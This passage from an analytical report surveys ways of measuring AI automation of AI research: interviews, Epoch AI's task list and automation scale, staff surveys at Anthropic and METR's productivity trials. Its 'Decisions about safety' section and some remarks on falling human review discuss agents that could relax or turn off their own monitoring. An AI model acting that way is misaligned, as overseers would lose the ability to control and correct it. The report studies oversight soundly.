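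Fifteen participants, including optimists and skeptics about AI progress, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Some described the missing ability as creativity and others as research taste. A forecaster at a nonprofit divided research skills into choosing experiments and implementing them, which is close to the split between research scientists and research engineers.

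Two participants thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. A PhD student made the related argument that most research ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize the valuable ones in advance. The student added that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, so they may be especially bad at spotting exceptions. On this view, "choosing the direction" involves both producing ideas and selecting among them, and AI could become good at producing ideas well before it becomes good at selecting them.

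Some participants did not expect the distinction to last. Seventeen participants described a progression in which AI first helps with programming, then takes on parts of projects by itself and eventually makes discoveries. One frontier lab scientist thought a model that was really good at coding would already be most of the way to doing machine learning research. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, since much of it could become a huge automated search over the choices that affect a model. In general, people at frontier labs saw a clearer path to automated research than academics did. They had seen more of the recent progress, but their employers also had reasons to be optimistic about it.

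The milestones participants suggested differ in the same way. One professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, though a model could do this without any research taste. The PhD student wanted to see AI propose a new way to improve trained models and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it).

Field wrote in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (August 2026) that AI had passed some of the participants' milestones since the interviews. The examples include top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and peer-reviewed workshop papers produced by Sakana's "AI Scientist". The Olympiad result is a weak test of the predictions because one participant already cited it in an interview.

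Participants in both Owen's and Field's interviews expected ideas and judgment to remain human work for longer than coding. Many of Field's participants still held this view after seeing an extra year of AI progress. Neither set of interviews directly measured what AI could do.

### The 2024 predictions two years later

Owen's participants made predictions for the five years to August 2029. Two expected that agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their current work. Four expected AI assistants to keep improving but to take over few tasks completely. The remaining two expected AI to help with easier programming but to have little effect on research.

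So far, the two most optimistic participants' forecasts have been the most accurate. According to Owen's web summary, six of the eight participants doubted that AI would soon be able to do tasks like the two proposed tests. By June 2026, less than two years after the study came out, Anthropic was reporting that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at well-specified experiments. One of the optimists also thought that AI might manage the next training run, which has not fully happened. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes labs as close to handing over the execution of research work entirely, but with people still making the most consequential decisions.

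The middle group's prediction depends on what counts as taking over a task completely. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, but engineers direct the AI and review its code. AI has largely automated coding if that means only writing the program, but has not fully automated it if coding includes this supervision.

The pessimists' predictions have been the least accurate. One participant doubted that training models to predict the next piece of text would produce the behavior needed for research, mathematics or first-rate software engineering. A year later, Field and colleagues noted that an OpenAI model had won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The same participant thought that an AI "co-pilot" could improve productivity by 20% to 50% at most, but recognized that AI that replaces a person's labor could have a much larger effect. The participant therefore erred mainly in underestimating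 how soon agents would do whole tasks.

Evidence about the overall pace of research also counts against the pessimists, though less decisively. The independent evaluator METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and only the bottom of that range would fit a prediction of little effect. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

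All eight of Owen's participants expected coding and debugging to be automated before the work of forming hypotheses and analyzing results. That order has held so far. Anthropic still lists choosing problems and judging which results to trust among people's advantages over Claude. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) provides some evidence from outside the labs. The study covered 152 papers chosen for talks at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. AI research agents were given background comparable to what the human researchers had, but in 456 attempts the agents often failed to arrive at the key decisions behind the papers. However, the study measured similarity to the human decisions, and a different decision may still have been a good one.

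## Task lists written by experts

A few well-informed people can also list research tasks by writing down everything they think the work involves. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho did this in June 2026 for Epoch AI's proposed O\*NET for AI research and development. Anthropic has since used their rating scale to report how much of its research is done by AI, and OpenAI has used their categories to sort its agents' work.

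### Sixty tasks in six categories

The three authors reviewed earlier studies, brainstormed the tasks that frontier labs currently do, and grouped them into six categories that follow the research cycle. Each category has several subcategories. The full list has more than sixty tasks, each with a description, examples and a rating of how much AI automates it.

The table's short category descriptions come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use agents. The examples for Design and Analyze come from the invented sparse-attention project.

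| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Whether to commit a lot of computing power to scaling up a project |
| 2. Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Working out how to compare sparse attention with the original |
| 3. Build | Code and datasets | Writing the code for an experiment |
| 4. Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watching a training run for problems |
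| 5. Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, work from outside the lab | Finding out why sparse attention lowered accuracy |
| 6. Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo that summarizes the main findings |

Each category also has inputs, which the work starts from, and outputs, which it produces. The input to Run might be a benchmark with all the software needed to test a model on it, and the output might be a set of final results. Inputs and outputs help to place borderline tasks. For example, fixing a mistake in the benchmark's code before anyone has used it would belong to Build, because Run starts from a benchmark that is ready to use.

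The authors did not observe or survey researchers at work, so the list could be missing tasks that earlier studies overlooked and none of the three thought of. Their biographies mention no job at a frontier lab, although Kwon worked on multilingual language models at LG AI Research. According to the newsletter edition, also from Epoch AI, the piece gives the authors' views, not those of the whole organization. Owen commented on the list before publication, so its points of agreement with the 2024 interviews are not independent confirmation.

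OpenAI's use of the categories is fairly weak evidence that they fit the work of a real lab, because a program that has to put every activity into one of six broad categories will do so even when none of them fits well.

### Keeping the machines running

The Run category includes much of the work on computing clusters that participants with small experiments barely mentioned to Owen. It has three subcategories. Monitoring runs (4.1) means watching training runs and tests while they are in progress, catching problems as they appear and getting the run back to a healthy state. Hardware infrastructure operations (4.2) means keeping large clusters working, busy and quick to recover from failures. Inference reliability engineering (4.3) means keeping the service that answers users' requests fast and stable. (Inference is the computation that a trained model does to produce an answer.)

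In the invented project, the 15 hours of launching and watching runs fall almost entirely under 4.1. The other two subcategories get no hours because the researcher relies on colleagues to look after the cluster. A log of one project's hours therefore leaves out work the project depends on.

The hours spent on that work can also greatly understate its importance. Suppose a training run uses 1,000 machines that must stay synchronized, so one failure stops them all. If an engineer takes two hours to find and replace the faulty machine, the lab loses 2,000 machine-hours.

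All three subcategories are mainly engineers' work, but some are closer to research than others. Someone estimating how fast a lab can improve its models might leave out 4.3, since keeping a product available to customers does not improve the next model. But the lab's own research agents also depend on inference, so an unreliable service could slow down research.

Some evidence suggests that AI can do a good deal of this work, which includes the operational tasks that contributors rated highest in *ZGCM-1*. But that project was probably much smaller than a frontier lab's. Owen found that monitoring looked easy to automate, while the outlook for organizing training across many machines was unclear. A single rating for everything under Run would hide that difference.

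### The automation scale

The authors give each task an automation level from 0 to 5. The last column of the table applies the scale to debugging in the invented project.

| Level | Definition | Debugging at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not used | AI contributes nothing | The researcher finds the bug without AI |
| 1. Marginal | AI is sometimes handy, for instance for looking things up, but the work and who does it stay the same | The researcher asks AI what an error message means |
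| 2. Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly directs the work and reviews all of it | AI suggests likely causes, and the researcher tests them |
| 3. Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts | AI tests each cause that the researcher names |
| 4. Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The researcher asks for a fix, corrects one wrong turn and approves the result |
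| 5. Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices the bug, fixes it and restarts the run |

Levels 1 to 4 are degrees of what Owen calls partial automation, and level 5 is roughly full automation. The scale doesn't measure Owen's third possibility, deskilling. A tool that let newcomers do debugging might be rated only 2, even though the lab could then hire quite different people.

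The levels depend on how people choose to use AI as well as on what it can do. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic is considering a requirement that people review and approve certain decisions as AI takes on more of Anthropic's research. A decision under such a rule could not go above level 4, however good AI became at making it. Conversely, if a busy team stops checking an agent's work, the task moves from level 4 to level 5 even if the agent has not improved. A rise in the ratings could therefore mean that AI has become more capable, that people have become less careful, or both.

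The same number can also mean different things on different scales. On the scale in *ZGCM-1*, AI that works independently stays at level 4 unless it also identifies research objectives itself and coordinates work across several research stages. An agent that kept a cluster running all year without supervision would therefore be at level 4 on that scale but at level 5 on Epoch AI's.

Averaging the levels is also a problem, because they are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. Two tasks at level 3 have the same average as one at level 1 and one at level 5, but in the first case people direct both tasks closely, while in the second AI does one task alone and hardly helps with the other.

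Denain, Kwon and Ho call their ratings "quite subjective" and suggest that tests inside labs could improve on them. The nine contributors to *ZGCM-1* each rated every category of work before settling on its level by consensus. None of them rated either design category (the model's architecture and its learning algorithm) above 3, so the low ratings for AI's design ability did not come from one or two harsh raters. Adding raters can reduce the effect of individual quirks but can't correct a belief that all the raters share. Putka and colleagues warn against measuring AI's impact with expert judgment alone, job postings alone or usage data alone.

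### Where to split a task

Economists have often classified tasks by whether they are routine and whether they are mental or manual, as David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane did. This was useful when computers could mainly do routine work, but *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* argues that language models can now do non-routine tasks too. Epoch AI's list uses a more direct rule, splitting a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times.

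Watching a training run is a good candidate for splitting. One part is noticing that the run has stopped and restarting it. Another is judging whether an odd dip in accuracy is serious enough to abandon an expensive run. An agent might be able to do the first part years before anyone would trust it with the second, so the rule would make them separate tasks.

The list breaks tasks that need research taste into especially small pieces, because people disagree about how soon AI will have it. One such task is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the further training that turns a model trained on huge amounts of text into a useful assistant. Others include deciding which experiment to run next and what to add to the lab's main model.

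Dividing taste into specific decisions makes disagreements about it easier to settle. Forecasters who disagree about whether AI has "taste" could check whether the post-training recipes that an agent recommended kept working at a larger scale. A poor choice of the next small experiment may waste a day, while a poor choice about the main model affects everything that the lab builds on it. A lab could therefore sensibly let AI choose small experiments much earlier than it lets AI make decisions about the main model.

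One weakness of the rule is that it relies on the kind of forecast the list is meant to inform. If the authors wrongly expect AI to automate two parts of a task together, they will list them as one task, and a later rating won't show the difference between the parts. The rule also affects how progress looks. With only a few broad tasks, the number that AI has automated would stay flat for long periods and then jump. Splitting each task into parts that AI automates earlier and later makes the same history look gradual.

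The authors also considered dividing the list by stage of model development into pre-training (initial training on huge amounts of text), post-training and inference. They decided against it because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, would appear under several stages, and others would not fit neatly under any. Real training is also more complicated than a sequence of two or three stages.

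Owen's version of the sparse-attention project illustrates the difficulty because it involves all three stages. It takes a pre-trained model, trains it further and aims to make inference cheaper.

Epoch AI says that sorting by stage might still be workable and would be better for some purposes. For example, someone who thinks most future progress will come from post-training would want to know how much of that work AI does, but the six categories combine post-training with everything else.

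### The same project on two lists

Neither Owen nor Epoch AI classified the 100-hour project, but their descriptions are detailed enough to classify each step. The last column shows which employee would usually be responsible for that step.

| Step | Hours | Owen's 2024 workflow | Epoch AI's 2026 list | Mainly whose work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the direction | 5 | High-level planning | Decide | Scientist |
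| Planning | 10 | Detailed planning | Design | Scientist |
| Coding | 25 | Prototype engineering | Build | Engineer |
| Debugging | 30 | Debugging | Build, Run or Analyze | Depends on the bug |
| Launching and watching runs | 15 | Organizing distributed training, monitoring training runs | Run | Engineer |
| Interpreting results | 10 | Analyzing results | Analyze, sometimes Decide | Scientist |
| Communication | 5 | Discussed but not rated | Communicate | Both |

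Debugging moves the most because it is one of Owen's eight tasks, but Epoch AI has no separate category for it. Its 30 hours therefore go to whichever category the problem arises in. Suppose the researcher spends 15 of those hours fixing code that crashes before training starts, which counts as Build, and five rescuing a stalled run, which counts as Run. The other ten go to finding out why the new model is less accurate than expected, which counts as Analyze because it starts from results and ends in an explanation.

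On those assumptions, Build has 40 hours, Run and Analyze have 20 each, Design has 10, and Decide and Communicate have five each. The engineer's categories, Build and Run, total 60 hours, and the scientist's total 35. If all debugging counted as engineering, the same work would be split 70 and 25, so the categories shift ten hours from the engineer to the scientist.

Owen's 2024 list puts both picking a research direction and thinking of ways to improve a system under high-level planning. Epoch AI's 2026 list separates them, with research ideas under Design and the choice of what to work on under Decide. A researcher who invents a new form of sparse attention and then decides to pursue it ahead of other projects does one kind of work by Owen's list and two by Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's division fits better with the view of some of Field and colleagues' participants that selecting ideas is harder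 than producing them.

Similarly, at the end of the project, someone has to judge whether the saving in computation is real and whether it is worth some lost accuracy in the main model. Owen's workflow puts the first judgment under analyzing results but has no separate step for the second, which is a decision that someone more senior often makes.

The two lists also differ in what their ratings measure, as do the other inventories of this work.

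| List | How its makers built it | Size | What the ratings measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| O\*NET's research scientist entry | Information from workers and occupational experts | 15 tasks | Whether a task is core, and how often people do it |
| Piskala | Public job descriptions and other material | 9 kinds of work | How involved each job title is |
| Owen | Interviews with eight researchers and engineers | 8 tasks | How hard a task would be to automate |
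| *ZGCM-1* | Nine contributors judging their own project | 11 categories | How much responsibility AI can take |
| Epoch AI | Literature review and brainstorming | More than 60 tasks | How much current AI automates a task |

Owen's ratings are predictions, while Epoch AI's describe the present. If Owen rated a task "easier" and Epoch AI gave it a low level two years later, the prediction could still be right, because AI might be about to take over the task, or labs might have had little reason to give it to AI. Comparing the order of tasks on the two lists is safer than comparing the ratings themselves.

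### How much each task should count

Epoch AI suggests tracking the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. The simplest version weights every task equally, so writing a memo counts as much as deciding what goes into the lab's main model.

Suppose AI does all the work in three of the invented project's seven steps: coding, debugging, and launching and watching runs. It has automated 43% of the steps, but 70 of the 100 hours. If the makers of the list then split "choosing the direction" into five finer tasks because it needs taste, AI has automated three of 11 tasks, or 27%, but still 70% of the hours. Dividing taste more finely makes disagreements clearer, but it also lowers the percentage of tasks automated for as long as AI is worse at those tasks.

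O\*NET partly addresses this problem by marking each task as core or supplementary and recording how often people do it, from once a year or less to hourly (*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, 2026). A list for frontier labs could include the same information, but frequency is a poor guide to importance in research. A lab may decide only a few times a year whether to start a very large training run, but each decision commits an enormous amount of computing power.

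Time shares have the same weakness. The researcher spends five hours choosing a direction, and if the choice is bad, the other 95 hours may be wasted.

OpenAI's report uses another weight, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that agents produce for each kind of work. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total in August 2026. That fraction would be small even if agents did all the planning, because a decision can take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. Agents probably did little of the planning, though, since OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities.

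The right weights depend on the purpose. Weighting tasks by hours is suitable for estimating how many people a lab needs. Estimating the speed of research requires knowing which tasks hold up the others. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to automate to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months. It adds that such an explosion could begin well before AI has automated everything. Putka and colleagues recommend as many as 16 separate indices of AI's impact for O\*NET instead of a single score, and separate figures may suit AI research better too.

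### Tasks that disappear and tasks that are new

Measuring a trend in the fraction of tasks automated also requires a stable task list, but AI changes the work researchers do. For example, AI may make it unnecessary to write a memo of main findings, which is one of the tasks on Epoch AI's list. OpenAI has reported that another task is already disappearing. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments were failing. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents became good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions.

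It isn't obvious how to rate a task that people have abandoned. Taken literally, the scale rates it 0 because nobody uses AI for it, even if AI is the reason it no longer exists. Suppose AI has automated 30 of 60 tasks, or 50%, and labs then drop six of the remaining 30 because AI has made them pointless. If the list's makers keep the six as tasks not automated by AI, the figure stays at 50%. It rises to 56% if they delete the six and to 60% if they count the six as automated.

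New tasks for people can lower the figure. If those labs had instead given people six new tasks, AI would have automated 30 of 66, or 45%, while doing as much as before. AI agents have already created some new tasks for people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week, and that people review about 50 of them.

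AI can also do things that people never did. *Four views of AI automation* argues that training models by reward on new tasks will make such activities possible inside labs. For example, an agent might reread the records of every past experiment each night to look for patterns. If this task were added to a list, it would start at level 5 and raise the fraction automated without reducing any researcher's work.

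A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, went further and called "fraction of work done by AIs" relatively useless as a measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. That seems too harsh for comparisons over a few months, when most tasks stay the same. But the change in work is a serious problem for the longer trends that Epoch AI hopes forecasters will extrapolate.

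O\*NET lists each new or revised task with its date and whether it came from someone in the occupation or from an outside expert. In August 2025, for instance, it listed coaching staff on sales tactics as a new task for sales managers. A similar record for AI research would let forecasters calculate the trend on both the original tasks and the current ones and see how much the results differ.

Denain, Kwon and Ho expect to rate the tasks again as AI improves, and they have asked researchers to point out missing tasks and poor descriptions. They also accept that a future AI system might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. In that case, a list based on human work "would completely miss the action," however detailed it was.

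### Decisions about safety

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* makes the most specific published criticism, pointing out that the list covers research decisions, such as whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project, but not safety-critical ones, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. It proposes a separate list of consequential decisions, which would also include deploying a model inside or outside the company, pausing development because of a risk assessment, and retiring a model.

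This omission is fairly minor for forecasting the speed of research, but it matters more now that labs use the list in public reports. A lab could accurately report that people make every research decision on the list, and readers still wouldn't know that an agent had the authority to turn off its own monitoring. Denain, Kwon and Ho could fix this by adding a few tasks to the Decide category.

The automation level also doesn't measure how much an agent can do. Suppose two agents choose their own experiments under light supervision, one with a single machine for an afternoon and the other with 1,000 machines for a month. Both are at level 4, but the second could do far more research and far more damage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* therefore recommends that labs also report how much computing power agents can use without asking anyone, and whether agents have access to training runs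 and to the tests that labs use to evaluate models.

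## Surveys of how researchers spend time and how much AI helps

Weighting a task list by hours requires data on how researchers spend their time, and the obvious way to get it is to ask them. But surveys of AI researchers cover three different questions: how people divide their time among tasks, which tasks they use AI for, and how much faster or more productive AI makes them.

Suppose the researcher in the sparse-attention project uses AI for debugging every day, and it cuts the debugging from 30 hours to 15. The whole project would shrink only from 100 hours to 85. A survey about use would list debugging as a daily AI task, and a survey about speed might record that AI doubled the researcher's debugging speed. Both results sound like large effects, but nobody could work out the effect on the whole project from them without knowing how long the debugging originally took.

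### How researchers divide their hours

No frontier lab appears to have published measurements of how its research staff spend their time, such as time diaries, in which employees note what they are doing through the day. Owen's 2024 interviews produced a few personal estimates, but nobody timed the work.

The survey closest to this topic is one of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran from February to April. The sample included 71 researchers, 87 software engineers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked how they divided their work time among activities and how much they used AI for each, but it did not have the capacity to analyze the answers about time.

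METR checked every response for signs of poor quality, including shares of work time that added up to an impossible total. Impossible totals were by far the most common problem, even though METR added up only the lowest figure consistent with each answer and flagged a response only if the total reached 150%. Some people may have counted the same hour under two activities, which is easy to do when debugging includes designing a small experiment. Simply asking researchers for percentages may not produce usable time shares.

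### What Anthropic's staff use Claude for

Much more is known about which tasks people use AI for. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Debugging was the most common use, with 55% of respondents using Claude for it daily, compared with 42% for understanding existing code and 37% for writing new features. High-level design and planning was among the less common uses, probably because people preferred to do it themselves.

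The questionnaire, published as Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, lists 11 tasks: new features, debugging, restructuring code, data science, user interfaces, understanding code, testing, documentation, infrastructure, learning, and high-level design. The list omits designing experiments, watching training runs, and judging whether a result is real, although respondents could add other tasks in their own words. It fits the 55 hours of coding and debugging in the sparse-attention project much better than the other 45 hours. The survey also measures how often people use Claude, not for how long, so someone who asks about one error message each morning counts as a daily user for debugging.

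Anthropic also asked employees whether their role was all research, mostly research, an even split, mostly engineering or all engineering. It published its breakdown by team, though a breakdown by this answer would have helped separate research from engineering.

On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Part of the gap exists because many people worked back and forth with Claude and checked its output. The wording may also contribute. Anthropic notes that some respondents may have taken full delegation to mean no checking at all, and others to mean light checking. The answers came in bands of 20 percentage points, so the lowest band included both people who could delegate nothing and people who could delegate most of a day's work each week.

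People chose what to delegate based on their preferences as well as Claude's ability. They tended to hand over work that was easy to check, self-contained or boring, and they said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. They kept for themselves strategic thinking and design decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organization. Several said this boundary was moving, and the models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, are now well out of date.

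Respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Combining the two averages gives about 16% of all their work. This additional work included useful but dull jobs such as documentation, and extras such as interactive charts. An inventory drawn up before AI tools would list few or no hours for it, so the inventory's time shares would now be wrong even if they were once accurate.

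For almost every task, respondents reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or work out what it had done. Anthropic could not tell whether the saved time went into more engineering, research, reviewing Claude's work or activities outside work. Only a study of time use could distinguish these.

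The sample probably leans toward people with strong views about Claude. About half the respondents answered a post on the company's internal chat, and the rest came from direct messages to 207 people, of whom 31% replied. Respondents also gave their names and work for the company that makes Claude, which may have affected their answers.

### Four times the output

In the same study, staff estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive on average. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would with no AI. This figure is an estimate of researcher uplift, the ratio of a person's total research output with AI to their output without it.

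The two figures don't show that uplift rose from 1.5 to 4 in seven months. The polls covered different groups, and the top answer in the earlier one, chosen by 14% of respondents, was "more than 100%," which would have included anyone who already believed in a fourfold gain. Still, the median estimate in March would have fallen in the highest band the previous August, and the models had improved a great deal in between.

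Anthropic expects the true uplift in March to have been "somewhat lower" than four, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and because developers in METR's research overestimated how much AI helped them. It doesn't say how much lower. The company still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

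Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, read literally, the claim implies Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if all its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour. Probably few people who say "about four times" have checked their answer against that trade.

Even a fourfold gain per person would not mean fourfold progress. In the system card for its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic reports a similar average gain from a survey of technical staff but estimates that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two, partly because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas at scale.

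### Feeling faster and being slower

The best evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them is a randomized trial METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterward, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

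That result measures AI's usefulness in early 2025, before most developers had adopted agents. It is now more useful as a reason for caution about surveys, because the developers' estimates were off by about 40 percentage points and got the direction of the effect wrong. Anthropic's staff had a harder estimate to make, since they had to imagine months of work without tools they used constantly, while the developers were judging work they had just done.

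Anthropic partly defends its staff's estimates. It argues that the conditions that slowed METR's developers, such as large, familiar codebases where much of the knowledge is unwritten, resemble those in which Anthropic's employees said they would rather not use Claude. People who delegate skillfully might therefore gain more than the developers in the trial did. The argument is reasonable, but it explains only why the true gain could be larger at Anthropic, and the staff could still be overestimating it.

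METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR's trial had become unreliable by then because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

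A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out even a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts the time by 10% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two. Over all ten, AI saves 26% of the time. If the developer keeps those last two out of the trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

Agents also made time hard to measure, since developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. The data also suggest that developers can partly predict where AI will help. TFD's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

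Both trials measured how long it takes to finish a software task, which is mostly work for research engineers. Neither tested frontier lab staff or research tasks such as choosing an experiment.

### Speed and value

METR's 2026 survey asked about both speed and value, because even people who judge their speed perfectly could overstate how much more they accomplish. Value meant what respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for value were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

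METR gives an example of how AI can speed up work by more than it increases the work's value. An academic spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work without AI, and the other four using AI to build a website that would otherwise have taken 120 hours. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so AI made it 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would never have spent three weeks on the website, and it may not be worth much.

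METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys count time savings of this kind. The March poll should have reduced the problem by asking only about the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway, though Anthropic suggests that some respondents may have missed that condition. METR's value figures also can't be used to correct Anthropic's four, because the two groups did different work with different models.

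METR's survey also has weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Two versions of the value question should have produced nearly the same answer but did not. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the first trial or because their work is different.

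For surveys inside labs, METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become. These respondents would be less likely than the colleagues themselves to mistake enjoyable work for productive work, though managers at AI companies might be optimistic for other reasons.

### Could AI replace an entry-level researcher?

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The survey of 16 employees was the main evidence because the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4," an entry-level researcher at the company, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools.

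METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the employee survey provided little evidence about the risk. One of its more serious objections was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so 16 people who each saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer as 16 who saw none. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. Based on its own trials, it also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, particularly what a model they had barely used might do with better tools.

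METR considered the sample size and the framing minor problems. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, a higher level in Anthropic's safety policy, and its introduction said employees' answers would help rule that level in or out. The key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, wording that could have nudged people toward low estimates.

Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely." Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but did not contact the people whose answers implied low risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations. The report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that this counted a missing response as a no, and it expected Anthropic to correct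 the report.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not remove anything.)

METR also questioned whether replacement was the right thing to ask about. An AI that did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the direction would not fully replace a researcher, but it could still speed up progress enormously. In the sparse-attention project, such an AI would do 80 of the 100 hours of work.

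For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not follow up with respondents this time, although it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. Because the question combined scientists and engineers, it is hard to use the results to compare the two roles. The weaknesses that staff reported are more informative, and included managing ambiguous tasks for a week, understanding the organization's priorities, research taste and checking its own work. These would limit a senior engineer as well as a scientist.

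### Recording hours with software

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, working with GovAI, a research group on AI governance, described 14 metrics of automation, ranging from tests of AI systems to the share of research spending that goes to computing power. The eighth is a more direct way of finding out how researchers spend their time. Software would record their time, using an AI system to look at what is on their screens and assign it to an activity.

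Eight of the suggested categories cover ordinary research, such as writing and debugging code, designing and running experiments, analyzing results, reading papers and attending meetings. Three cover work with AI: directing coding assistants, reviewing what AI produces, and debugging its behavior or output. Labs would report the mean and median share of time for each category across all their researchers and track the changes. They would record time continuously, but the proposal doesn't set a reporting interval.

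According to Chan and colleagues, a large shift in researchers' time from ordinary research to working with AI would be strong evidence of automation. The table shows an invented example of that shift in the sparse-attention project, with simplified categories and the assumption that agents do most of the coding.

| Activity | Hours without AI | Share | Hours with agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
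| Writing and debugging code | 55 | 55% | 5 | 10% |
| Directing AI and reviewing its work | 0 | 0% | 10 | 20% |
| Running and monitoring experiments | 15 | 15% | 5 | 10% |
| Choosing the direction and planning | 15 | 15% | 15 | 30% |
| Analyzing results | 10 | 10% | 10 | 20% |
| Communication | 5 | 5% | 5 | 10% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 50 | 100% |

The share of time spent on planning doubles even though this project gets no more planning than before, because the researcher can now finish two such projects in 100 hours and has to plan both. If a lab published only percentages, readers might mistake faster coding for more thoughtful research.

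Time spent reviewing also measures how closely people supervise AI. Like a rise in automation levels, a fall in review time is ambiguous, because agents may have improved or people may have become less careful. Another proposed metric, the proportion of AI-produced work found to have defects, would help distinguish these explanations. A fall in review time would be worrying if defects rose at the same time, especially if people found them only after the code was in use.

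An Anthropic engineer estimated in 2025 that their job had shifted by at least 70% toward reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. The share of time this engineer spends on coding would have hardly changed in a task inventory that counts review as coding, but would have fallen sharply in one that lists review separately.

Time-tracking software would avoid the impossible totals in METR's survey, but Chan and colleagues point out that it would miss thinking away from the computer and the mental effort of reviewing. It also records only the person's time, so if a researcher reads a paper while six agents write code, it will log only the reading. And once AI writes nearly all the code, it may be hard to distinguish ordinary debugging from debugging AI's output in the software's records, since they will usually be the same.

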